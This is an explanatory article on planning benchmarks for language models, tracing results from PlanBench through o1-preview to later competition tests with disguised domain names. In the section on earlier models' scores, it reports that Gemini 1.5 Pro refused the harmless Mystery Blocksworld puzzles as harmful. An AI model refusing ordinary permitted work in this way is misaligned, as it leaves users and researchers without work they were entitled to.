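# Why reasoning-trained models such as OpenAI o1 solve planning problems that earlier language models failed

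## Planning problems and how language models are trained to solve them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Typical uses include routing deliveries and controlling elevators. For decades, researchers have written programs called classical planners, which take a formal description of a problem and search through possible sequences of actions. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead produce text one piece at a time, and their designers did not build them to plan.

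For several years, language models were bad at planning. On a standard set of 600 small block-stacking problems, the best model solved 62.6%, and none solved 5% when the testers replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning model", which is a language model further trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the reworded ones.

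### States, actions and plans

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment, such as "block A is on the table" or "the hand is empty". Any fact not on the list counts as false. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before the action, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, and it need not describe the whole final state. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions are true immediately before that action and the goal is met after the last one.

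In symbols, write pre(a), add(a) and del(a) for the preconditions of an action a, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Carrying out a in state S is possible only if S contains all of pre(a), and the new state is

S′ = (S \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which is to say: strike out the facts that a makes false, then write in the facts that it makes true. Nothing happens by chance, and nothing changes except through the actions. Checking a plan therefore takes no ingenuity, since a program can apply this rule once per action and compare the result with the goal. Finding a plan can be far harder, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step.

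The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 so that competing planners could run on the same problems. A PDDL description comes in two files. The domain file holds the kinds of fact and the actions, and it stays the same from one problem to the next. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is the action of putting down a block:

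```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

The variable `?ob` can stand for any block. The hand can put down a block only while holding it. Afterwards, the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty. Researchers commonly grade the plans that language models write with a program called VAL, which checks plans against such files.

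### A Blocksworld problem in full

Blocksworld is a planning domain in which one hand stacks blocks on a table. Slaney and Thiébaux concede in *Blocks World* that it has little direct practical significance, but it has been by far the most common example in the planning literature since the 1960s. It is also the main domain of *PlanBench*, the test suite that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built for language models. Their version has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another, and stack a block on another. The hand holds one block at a time and can take a block only if it is clear, meaning that nothing sits on it.

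Suppose block C is on block A, and A and block B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which takes six actions to build.

| Step | Action | What must hold first | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put down C | holding C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B on the table, B clear, hand empty | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
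| 4 | Stack B on C | holding B, C clear | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A on the table, A clear, hand empty | B on C, A in the hand |
| 6 | Stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B on C |

The obvious approach, achieving the two parts of the goal one at a time, creates extra work whichever part comes first. To achieve "A on B" first, the hand unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. These four legal actions achieve half of the goal, but B is now underneath A, so the hand cannot move B onto C until it takes A off again. The repair takes six more actions, for a total of ten. Starting with "B on C" is no better, because C is still on A, so stacking B on C leaves A at the bottom of a tower of three.

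A step can satisfy part of a goal and still be a mistake. Some planners of the early 1970s had trouble with this because they worked on each part of a goal separately. The problem is called Sussman's anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who made it famous.

### The same problem in disguise

Familiar words such as "block" let a language model draw on its training text, which is full of remarks about stacking things and may well include this very problem. To separate such background knowledge from the ability to work with stated rules, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues also supplied obfuscated problems, which keep the rules but replace the names with misleading words or random strings. In the best-known set, Mystery Blocksworld, "clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain", and one object being on another becomes one object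 "craving" another.

Step 1 of the plan above is now "feast object c from object a". It requires "c craves a", "province c" and "harmony" to be true. It makes all three false and makes "pain c" and "province a" true. Step 2 is now "succumb object c". It requires "pain c" to be true, then makes it false and makes "province c", "planet c" and "harmony" true. These are the same rules as for unstacking C and putting it down, with only the words changed.

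A classical planner ignores what names mean, so the disguise does not affect it. In the 2024 tests, the planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in both forms, in about a quarter of a second each. People would presumably slow down on the disguised form, so a lower score there does not by itself show that a model cannot reason. The added difficulty is a less convincing explanation when a model solves more than half of the plain problems but almost none of the disguised ones.

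### Solving Blocksworld without search

One procedure solves every solvable Blocksworld problem without choosing between alternatives. It puts every block on the table, working down each tower from the top, then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, point out that this takes at most 2m moves for m blocks, and that the time needed to write out the plan grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Each move consists of a lift and a placement, so the plan has at most 4m PlanBench actions. For Sussman's anomaly, the procedure produces exactly the six actions listed in the table.

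A correct Blocksworld plan is not by itself evidence that a model searched, meaning that it considered alternative sequences of actions, judged where they lead and chose among them. The model might have learned the table-first strategy from its training text, in which case it would only need to keep track of where the blocks are after each action. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) examined the reasoning that Google's Gemini models write before answering and found that it often follows this strategy on Blocksworld.

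However, earlier language models could not reliably carry out a procedure over many steps, even when they were given it. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) included the table-first procedure and worked examples in their prompts, but the models still went wrong as the number of blocks grew.

The recipe also shows why it matters whether a test asks for any valid plan or for a shortest one. Take a tower of ten blocks in which only the top block is out of place and belongs on the table. One move is enough. The table-first procedure dismantles the whole tower and rebuilds it, in seventeen moves. Gupta and Nau give a more careful version, which leaves alone every block already in its final position and moves a block straight to its destination where it can; they prove that its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest. (Stechly and colleagues credit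 the crude version with the same guarantee, but the ten-block tower is a counterexample.)

Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest blocks-world plan is NP-hard, so no known method can do it for all problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. The difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks. Suppose block P is on Q and block R is on S, and the goal is to have P on S and R on Q. Each upper block occupies the other's destination, so one of them has to move to the table temporarily. Either will do if this is the only deadlock, but when many deadlocks overlap, moving one well-chosen block may free several others, and it is hard to find the smallest set of blocks to move aside. This difficulty doesn't arise in Sussman's anomaly, which contains no deadlock.

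PlanBench tests separately whether a model can find a valid plan and whether it can find the shortest one. In one example, yellow is on orange, red is on blue, and the goal is to have orange on red. This takes four actions: take yellow off orange, put it on the table, pick up orange, and put it on red. OpenAI's GPT-4 used six because it first moved red from blue to the table as well. The table-first recipe gives the same plan, which is valid but fails the test for the shortest plan. The o1-preview scores quoted above are for valid plans.

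Grading also depends on whether a task requires any valid plan or a shortest one. The training scheme in *ProtoReasoning* (2025) accepts any plan that passes VAL, without comparing it to a reference answer. For shortest-plan tasks, however, a classical planner must first compute the minimum length.

### How language models learn

Training begins with next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each point in a large body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly. Given a planning problem, it produces something that looks like a plan, but this stage of training doesn't test whether each action is legal after the ones before it.

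Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training method on chosen examples, each pairing a request with the desired answer. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, prepared 40,000 problems from ten planning domains, had a classical planner solve them, and trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) to reproduce the solutions. One drawback is that a problem usually has many valid plans but the training example contains only one, so training penalizes the model for any probability it gives to a different, equally good plan.

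Chatbot developers commonly add a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the first model. DeepSeek-AI describes this method in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The method rewards answers that people like, which may include plans that don't work, since raters may not check them.

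Chain-of-thought prompting requires no training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, included worked examples with intermediate steps in the prompt, and large models then wrote their own steps before answering. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so writing out steps lets the model do more computation on longer problems and refer back to what it has written. One prompt that Stechly and colleagues tried for planning gave the state before each action, the reason the action was legal, and the state after it.

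Training by reward returns to changing the model, but without a text to copy. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. In a further experiment Belcamino and colleagues used VAL as the scorer:

| Outcome of the plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid, and reaches the goal | +1.0 |
| Legal throughout, but does not reach the goal | +0.1 |
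| Contains an action whose preconditions do not hold | −0.1 |
| Unreadable, or fails in some other way | 0.0 |

Suppose the model makes three attempts at the worked problem. The first is the six-action plan, which scores 1.0. The second clears C away, stacks A on B and stops there, which breaks no rule and scores 0.1. The third begins by picking up A while C is still on top of it, and scores −0.1. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average, about 0.33, so it makes the first plan more likely and the other two less likely, including the one that broke no rule. Oddly, an unreadable answer scores higher than a readable plan with one illegal action. When the researchers started from the model as downloaded, it succeeded so rarely that there was hardly any reward to learn from, so they had to apply supervised fine-tuning first.

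Their results suggest that reward may not be the whole explanation. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 82.9% on new problems from the ten domains in its training data and 0% on two other domains. Training by reward plateaued after half as many passes through the data, and the score on the two other domains stayed at zero. The study tested only one small model, with a single run per setting, and the model wrote its plans without reasoning first.

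o1 does write reasoning beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of the model, large-scale reinforcement learning taught it to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI did not publish the method. A rival whose method is public, the Chinese company DeepSeek, rewarded correct final answers and put no constraint on the reasoning that led to them, as DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explains.

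Several things therefore changed at once between earlier language models and o1. o1 was trained by reward on its own reasoning, and it writes far more before it answers, so it uses more computation on each problem. Its training data may also have included more planning problems or more worked solutions to them. Which of these differences explains the difference in results? And did o1 learn something like search, or does it only follow more reliably a procedure that was already in the training text?

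## PlanBench results before and after o1

The 600 Blocksworld problems in PlanBench are small, with three to five blocks each and solutions of 2 to 16 actions. Five blocks can stand on a table in only 501 arrangements, so a program could examine all of them almost instantly. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), 50 participants were given one Blocksworld problem each. Of these, 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

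A generator writes random problems in PDDL, and templates from Valmeekam and colleagues turn every fact and action into an English sentence. The language model answers in English, another program converts its plan back into PDDL, and VAL checks the result automatically. An answer that the program cannot convert counts as wrong. Some prompts contain only the rules and the problem, while others add one solved example.

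### Scores of earlier models

By September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues had tested ten earlier language models from four companies. These are the six that did best on the plain problems without an example, with the number each solved out of 600:

| Model | Plain, no example | Plain, one example | Mystery, no example | Mystery, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |
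| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |

Llama's score of 376 is the 62.6% quoted earlier. Five of the six models scored lower on the plain problems when given a solved example. Skill at the plain problems also did not predict skill at the disguised ones, since GPT-4 has the lowest score in the first column and the highest in the last. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no answers to the Mystery problems because it classed the requests as harmful. All of these scores are now out of date. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved 245 of 360 new problems, compared with 234 for the best classical planner.

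### The "approximate retrieval" reading

Valmeekam and colleagues took the scores as evidence that these models work by "approximate retrieval". On this view, a model assembles an answer that resembles its training text rather than working out what each action does. It would then fail when the names are disguised, because nothing in that text resembles the disguised problem. An earlier test also fits this view. The researchers took problems that InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, had solved, and changed the example in the prompt. The model then got many of them wrong.

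In their most direct test, Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 what the disguised terms meant. The prompt explained that "harmony" is a codeword for an empty hand, translated every other fact and action the same way, and invited the model to think in blocks and translate its answer back at the end. GPT-4 solved 10% of these problems. It could solve about 35% of the plain versions, and language models are good at translation, so a model able to combine the two skills should have solved close to 35%.

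Another possible explanation, besides retrieval, is that GPT-4 often lost track of the blocks, which would make it fail at planning whether or not it could search. PlanBench includes tasks that isolate parts of planning. In one, the model receives a state and a legal sequence of actions and has to give the resulting state, which requires no choice of actions and no search. GPT-4 got 191 of 600 right (31.8%), slightly fewer than when it had to find plans. In another, the prompt contains a solved problem followed by the same problem with its goals listed in a different order, so the model only has to copy the plan. GPT-4 got 461 of 600 right.

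Poor state tracking cannot fully explain GPT-4's failures either. Valmeekam and colleagues regraded its plans under looser rules, a technique that classical planners use to estimate how far away a goal is. They ignored all preconditions, so no action could be illegal, and let no fact become false, so no action could undo an earlier one. Under these rules, a plan fails only if it lacks an action needed to produce part of the goal. About 39% of the plans still failed, and leaving out such an action is a more basic mistake than misjudging where a block is.

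### Training on example plans

Supervised fine-tuning should have helped if the models failed only because they had seen too few plans. Valmeekam and colleagues collected 1,000 Blocksworld problems from outside the test set, each with its plan, then trained GPT-3 on 800 and kept 200 for validation. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had solved 6 of the 600 test problems with an example in the prompt. Afterward it solved 122, about 20%. They concluded that fine-tuning has a limited effect, which is a harsh judgment given that improvement.

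Later work supports a more generous conclusion. *Unlocking Large Language Model's Planning Capabilities with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning* (2024) reports large gains on Blocksworld from as few as 100 example plans. It also reports that when the models failed before fine-tuning, they had followed the answer format but written wrong plans. The small model of Belcamino and colleagues did well only on the domains it had trained on. Together, these results suggest that example plans can teach a model a domain, but nobody had used them to produce an ability to plan that carried over to new rules.

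### Prompts with worked reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting could help a model track state by having it write the state down after every action. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 received an example in the state-tracking format described earlier and was asked to answer in the same format. It solved 214 plain problems, up from 206 without chain-of-thought prompting, and 54 Mystery problems, up from 26. The Mystery score of 9% is the highest achieved by any model before o1 without a translation of the disguised words.

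Stechly and colleagues tested how specific such instructions must be to work. They used an even easier kind of problem, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The model only has to find the bottom block and stack the others in the order the goal gives. The 261 problems had 3 to 20 blocks, while the worked examples for this kind of problem had 2 or 3.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
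|---|---|---|
| Rules and problem only | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, plus "let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples tracking the state after each action | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of the table-first procedure | 51.3% | 37.1% |
| Examples of building one tower from the table | 59.3% | 24.5% |

In tests by Stechly and colleagues, the table-first procedure, which works for every Blocksworld problem, gave GPT-4 most of the full improvement and helped Claude more than the narrowest instructions did. These results do not quite support their conclusion that only the narrowest instructions produce anything near the full improvement. They have stronger evidence that, whichever prompt they used, accuracy fell steeply once the towers grew taller than those in the examples, which would not have happened if the models had learned the procedure from the prompt.

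In the same paper, Stechly and colleagues tested whether models fail on long problems because a small error rate at each step adds up. They used arithmetic expressions built from one-digit numbers, in which every intermediate result is also a single digit. Only 118 different steps can occur in such an expression, and all five models they tested got every one right in isolation. But even with worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo solved only about half of the full expressions, and it did worse as they grew longer. The difficulty was in carrying the procedure through a long text.

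Feedback helped GPT-4 more than advice did. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 plain problems that GPT-4 had failed, checked each plan with VAL, and sent GPT-4 the error that VAL had found, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of the 50, after fewer than four rounds on average. With the same procedure, it solved 5 of 50 Mystery Blocksworld problems that it had failed. An earlier model could often reach a correct plan if it received reliable feedback on its errors and the problem used familiar words.

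### o1-preview and o1-mini

OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, together with o1-preview. Valmeekam and colleagues published their first results about a week later. The figures for o1-mini on random strings and on long problems come from the group's next paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

| Test | Best earlier result | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 600 problems | 62.6% | 56.6% | 97.8% |
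| Mystery Blocksworld, 600 problems | 4.3% (9% with worked reasoning, 10% with the translation) | 19.1% | 52.8% |
| Random strings as names, 600 problems | 2% | 3.5% | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 110 longer problems | not reported | 0.9% | 23.6% |

On plain Blocksworld, o1-mini did worse than Llama, yet on the Mystery set it solved more than four times as many problems as any earlier model had under the same kind of prompt. Extra familiarity with block stacking would have produced the opposite pattern. Whatever OpenAI changed helped the model follow unfamiliar rules. This is hard to explain as approximate retrieval, and proponents of that explanation acknowledged the difficulty, proposing that o1 had moved from approximate retrieval to "approximate reasoning".

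The Mystery vocabulary had been public since 2022, and OpenAI might have trained on it. To guard against this contamination, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced every name with a fresh random string of sixteen letters and digits. The score of 37.3% on these problems rules out a memorized dictionary as the full explanation of the Mystery result. The drop from 52.8% is harder to interpret because they also changed the format of the prompt.

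Problem length was a greater obstacle. The 110 longer problems have 6 to 20 blocks and need at least 20 actions, with ordinary names throughout. o1-preview solved 26 of them, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions. (For o1-mini, a copy of the benchmark's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*, lists 10% where the paper has 0.9%.)

One published answer shows such a failure. The problem starts with six blocks in a single tower, in the order D, B, F, E, C, A from top to bottom, and the goal is a tower in the order D, B, C, A, F, E. o1-preview correctly takes D off and puts it on the table, then lifts B. Its fourth action is to stack B on C, which is illegal because E and F are still on top of C, so the plan fails there. The next two actions add to the error by putting D on B. The remaining sixteen would be correct if B and D were lying on the table. If o1-preview had put B down at the fourth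 step and skipped the next two, it would have had a valid plan of 20 actions. The overall strategy was sound, but o1-preview tracked the positions of the blocks incorrectly.

### Problems with no solution

A planner should also be able to report that no plan exists. OpenAI had presented o1 as able to do this, so Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems impossible by adding one more condition to each goal. In one case the goal requires C to be on D and D to be on C, a contradiction that can be recognized without any search.

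o1-preview recognized 27 of the 100 as impossible. For 19 it returned an empty plan without comment, and for the other 54 it wrote out a full plan, which was bound to be wrong. With random strings it recognized 16%. It also declared 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems impossible, a mistake that earlier models had hardly ever made, because they hardly ever called anything impossible.

Some of o1-preview's wrong answers included justifications. One was that a goal had been true at some point during the plan and should therefore still count. Another was that A was "on" C because A was on B and B was on C. The researchers then restated the problems in PDDL to remove ambiguity about what "on" meant, and the figures above come from that version.

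### Cost, time and reasoning tokens

o1-preview needed 40 seconds on average for a plain problem, 83 for a Mystery problem and 111 for one with random strings, against Fast Downward's quarter of a second. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $3.69 with o1-mini, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o and $1.80 for GPT-4. Running Fast Downward on a personal computer cost practically nothing.

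Most of the expense comes from reasoning tokens, the hidden text that o1 writes before its answer and that OpenAI bills as output. The number of these tokens is weak, indirect evidence about what o1 does. On Mystery Blocksworld, the average number rose with the length of the shortest plan, then levelled off even though longer plans should have required more tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that o1-preview could use only a limited number of tokens, which would also have lowered its scores on long problems.

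Another comparison bears more closely on search. A search program has to examine more situations for some problems than for others, even when the plans are equally long. On plain Blocksworld, the number of reasoning tokens did not track the number of situations such a program would have to examine. This would be expected if the model followed a recipe like the table-first procedure, where the work depends on the number of blocks. But it does not rule out search, since the model could have searched in a different order from the program or run into the token limit.

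### Other domains and an external checker

o1-preview's results outside Blocksworld were uneven. GPT-4 had solved 14% of PlanBench's problems in Logistics, where trucks and airplanes deliver packages. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that o1-preview solved 94%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, o1-preview solved 12.7%. A wrong push in Sokoban may be irreversible, whereas in Blocksworld the hand can always undo a mistake by taking the tower apart.

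The same paper extended the tests to scheduling, with problems in graph coloring, travel planning, trip planning and calendar planning. These tasks require an arrangement that satisfies many constraints at once, and there may be no simple method for finding one. Valmeekam and colleagues mention that Atharva Gundawar, a member of the group, found that o1 did not do well on two existing scheduling benchmarks, TravelPlanner and Natural Plan.

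A pilot study from the University of Texas, *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024), compared GPT-4, o1-mini and o1-preview on six domains with about ten problems each. In Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms, o1-preview found a valid plan for 90% of the problems but an optimal one for only 70%. With ten problems, a single answer moves a score by ten points, so this gap may be chance. The superfluous actions that make a plan suboptimal are typical of a fixed recipe, but a hasty search would leave them in too. In Tyreworld, which involves replacing flat tires, o1-preview's score fell from 100% to 20% when the researchers replaced the names with random symbols. That fall is too large to be chance, and it shows that the sensitivity to names was not limited to block stacking. o1-preview also had trouble in Termes, where robots build structures out of blocks, and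 in general with tasks that required tracking positions in several dimensions.

The most informative result in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* may come from pairing o1-preview with an external verifier, in a setup similar to the earlier one with GPT-4. The model proposes a plan, the verifier tests it, and if the plan fails, the model tries again. On the 110 longer Blocksworld problems, this raised the score from 23.6% to 98.2%. Since the verifier doesn't supply plans, o1-preview itself produced a correct plan for nearly all of these problems within a few attempts, and its failures on the first attempt were largely errors it had not caught. Self-verification was evidently a weak point of o1-preview on long problems, though it may have helped on short ones.

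### Why the comparison does not isolate a cause

The natural baseline for o1 is the model OpenAI trained it from, which OpenAI has not identified. Valmeekam and colleagues guess that it was a modified GPT-4o. Given no example, GPT-4o solved 35.5% of the plain problems and none of the Mystery problems. Even if they are right, the two models also differ in training, data and length of reasoning, and any of these differences might account for a good part of the gain.

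Spending alone differed about 65-fold, and the 2024 tests did not give earlier models a similar budget. A later case study by the same group, in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), found that other ways of using more computation per answer could match o1 at the same price. This is a reason to doubt that training by reward was necessary for these scores, though it does not show how o1 itself achieved them.

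The effect of training data is harder to assess from outside OpenAI. Because the test used fresh random strings, o1-preview could not have memorized the answers in that form, but OpenAI could have trained it on thousands of other planning problems with scrambled names, and the test would not reveal this. The grading also differed slightly. Earlier models had to follow a prescribed format, while the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to convert o1-preview's freer answers into PDDL. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because the fine-tuning study traced the earlier failures to wrong plans, not wrong formatting.

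OpenAI also concealed the reasoning trace and reportedly threatened to withdraw access from users who tried to extract it. The University of Texas study credits o1-preview's better state tracking to a "self-evaluation mechanism", but its researchers could see only the final answers, which are unreliable evidence of how o1-preview found a plan. In one random-string problem, object 1 is on object 2 and the goal is to have object 2 on object 1. o1-preview correctly begins with the action that lifts object 1 off object 2, but then wrongly explains that this action "reverses the relationship" between them.

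## Results on longer and disguised planning problems since o1

After o1-preview, later models had little room to improve on PlanBench's plain Blocksworld problems. Corrêa and colleagues built a much harder test from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, a regular contest between planning programs. They generated 45 new problems in each domain, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that the problems were in a model's training data. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with PlanBench's five, and some need plans of more than 1,000 actions.

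### Competition problems

Each model received the domain and problem files in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a search program and run it. VAL checked the plans. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes for each problem on a single processor core. LAMA is the usual baseline in studies of language models, and the other two had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all names with random strings and repeated the test.

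| Solver | Plain, of 360 | Disguised, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

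Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, but it attempted each problem only once, and a second run might reverse such a small lead. A user who picked the best of the three planners for each domain would also have solved 253 problems. Still, a few years earlier, comparing a language model with these planners would have seemed pointless. The largest improvement in the table is from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months apart in 2025. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably accounts for it. That is plausible, although the two models may differ in many other ways, as GPT-4o and o1 did.

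The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with robots | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
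| Rovers | Collect samples and images and send the data | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Pick up spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |

The models do best, relative to the planners, in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions recur. In Spanner, picking up every spanner before going to the gate is enough, and three of the models solved all 45 problems. They do worst in Rovers, where several vehicles have to share out the work, and in Sokoban, with its irreversible pushes. In Miconic, an elevator can serve its passengers one after another, so little planning is needed, and all three planners solved every problem. But with up to 470 passengers the plans are very long, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine problems.

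Even so, several of the models' valid plans exceed 200 actions, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 actions for a Miconic problem. To have even odds of completing a plan that long without a mistake, a model must average no more than about one error per 2,500 actions. Whatever limited GPT-4's planning therefore affects these models far less.

Reasoning models still need far more computing resources than classical planners, which use 8 gigabytes of memory and often finish in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone takes up more than 1,000 gigabytes on graphics processors. The test also accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan.

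### Disguised domains that Gemini recognized

DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems when they were disguised, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. But Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536.

A small drop in performance on disguised problems does not necessarily mean that the model reasons from the rules alone, because it may recognize the original domain. Corrêa and colleagues found in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces that it often did. For instance, a grid on which one object pushes another can only be Sokoban, whatever the names. The model consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

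Recognizing a disguised domain gave the model no visible advantage. When the problems were disguised, the number it solved fell from 141 to 134 in the four domains it did not recognize and from 104 to 97 in the four it did. The net loss was seven in both groups, although the recognized group started from a smaller total. If the model's disguised score came mainly from recalling known domains, it should have done much worse in the unrecognized ones.

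Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with scrambled names than with the original ones, so chance alone changes these figures by several problems. A model may also exploit a problem's resemblance to something in its training text without naming that source. The result is evidence against pure recall of named domains, but the model may still draw on more general habits, such as finishing one delivery before starting the next.

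Recognizing the domain could help most in Blocksworld, because a model that knows the problem is about blocks can apply the table-first procedure, which Gemini often follows, under any vocabulary. DeepSeek-R1 apparently could not do this, as its Blocksworld score fell from 19 to 3 when the problems were disguised. It had also solved 15 problems across Floortile and Sokoban, but solved none in either domain under disguise. In Spanner, its score fell only from 38 to 34. The same disguise therefore affected Gemini and R1 quite differently, and R1 seems to have relied on familiar names in the domains that the planning literature discusses most.

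Other work from late 2026 confirms that names still matter to some reasoning models. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 60% of the problems in one disguised task, and 98% when the prompt asked it to translate the names into sensible ones first. The model could evidently combine translating with planning without a dictionary, something GPT-4 could not do even with one, but o4-mini did not always do so unprompted.

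Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the facts of Blocksworld a few at a time. The share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with everything renamed. The model attempted a plan every time, and the extra failures came from malformed actions and actions that were illegal at that point in the plan. The underlying problems were identical, so the drop came from the vocabulary alone.

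### Apple's puzzles and the dispute over them

The competition results are hard to reconcile with a paper that attracted far more attention, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In June 2025 this paper, from a group at Apple, reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. The group tested DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in "thinking" mode, and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size.

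| Puzzle | Task | Moves in a shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one free space | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
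| Blocks World | Merge two stacks of blocks into one, in alternating order | Grows roughly in line with n | By 30 blocks |

On small puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off and DeepSeek-V3, which both answer without long reasoning, did as well as or better than their reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on what such models gain from longer reasoning.

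They also gave the models a solution procedure, and it did not help. This is striking for Tower of Hanoi, where the procedure specifies every move, but much less so for Checker Jumping, where the "algorithm" tries every legal move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that followed it faithfully would have to write out an exhaustive search, which is surely harder than solving the puzzle with a little insight.

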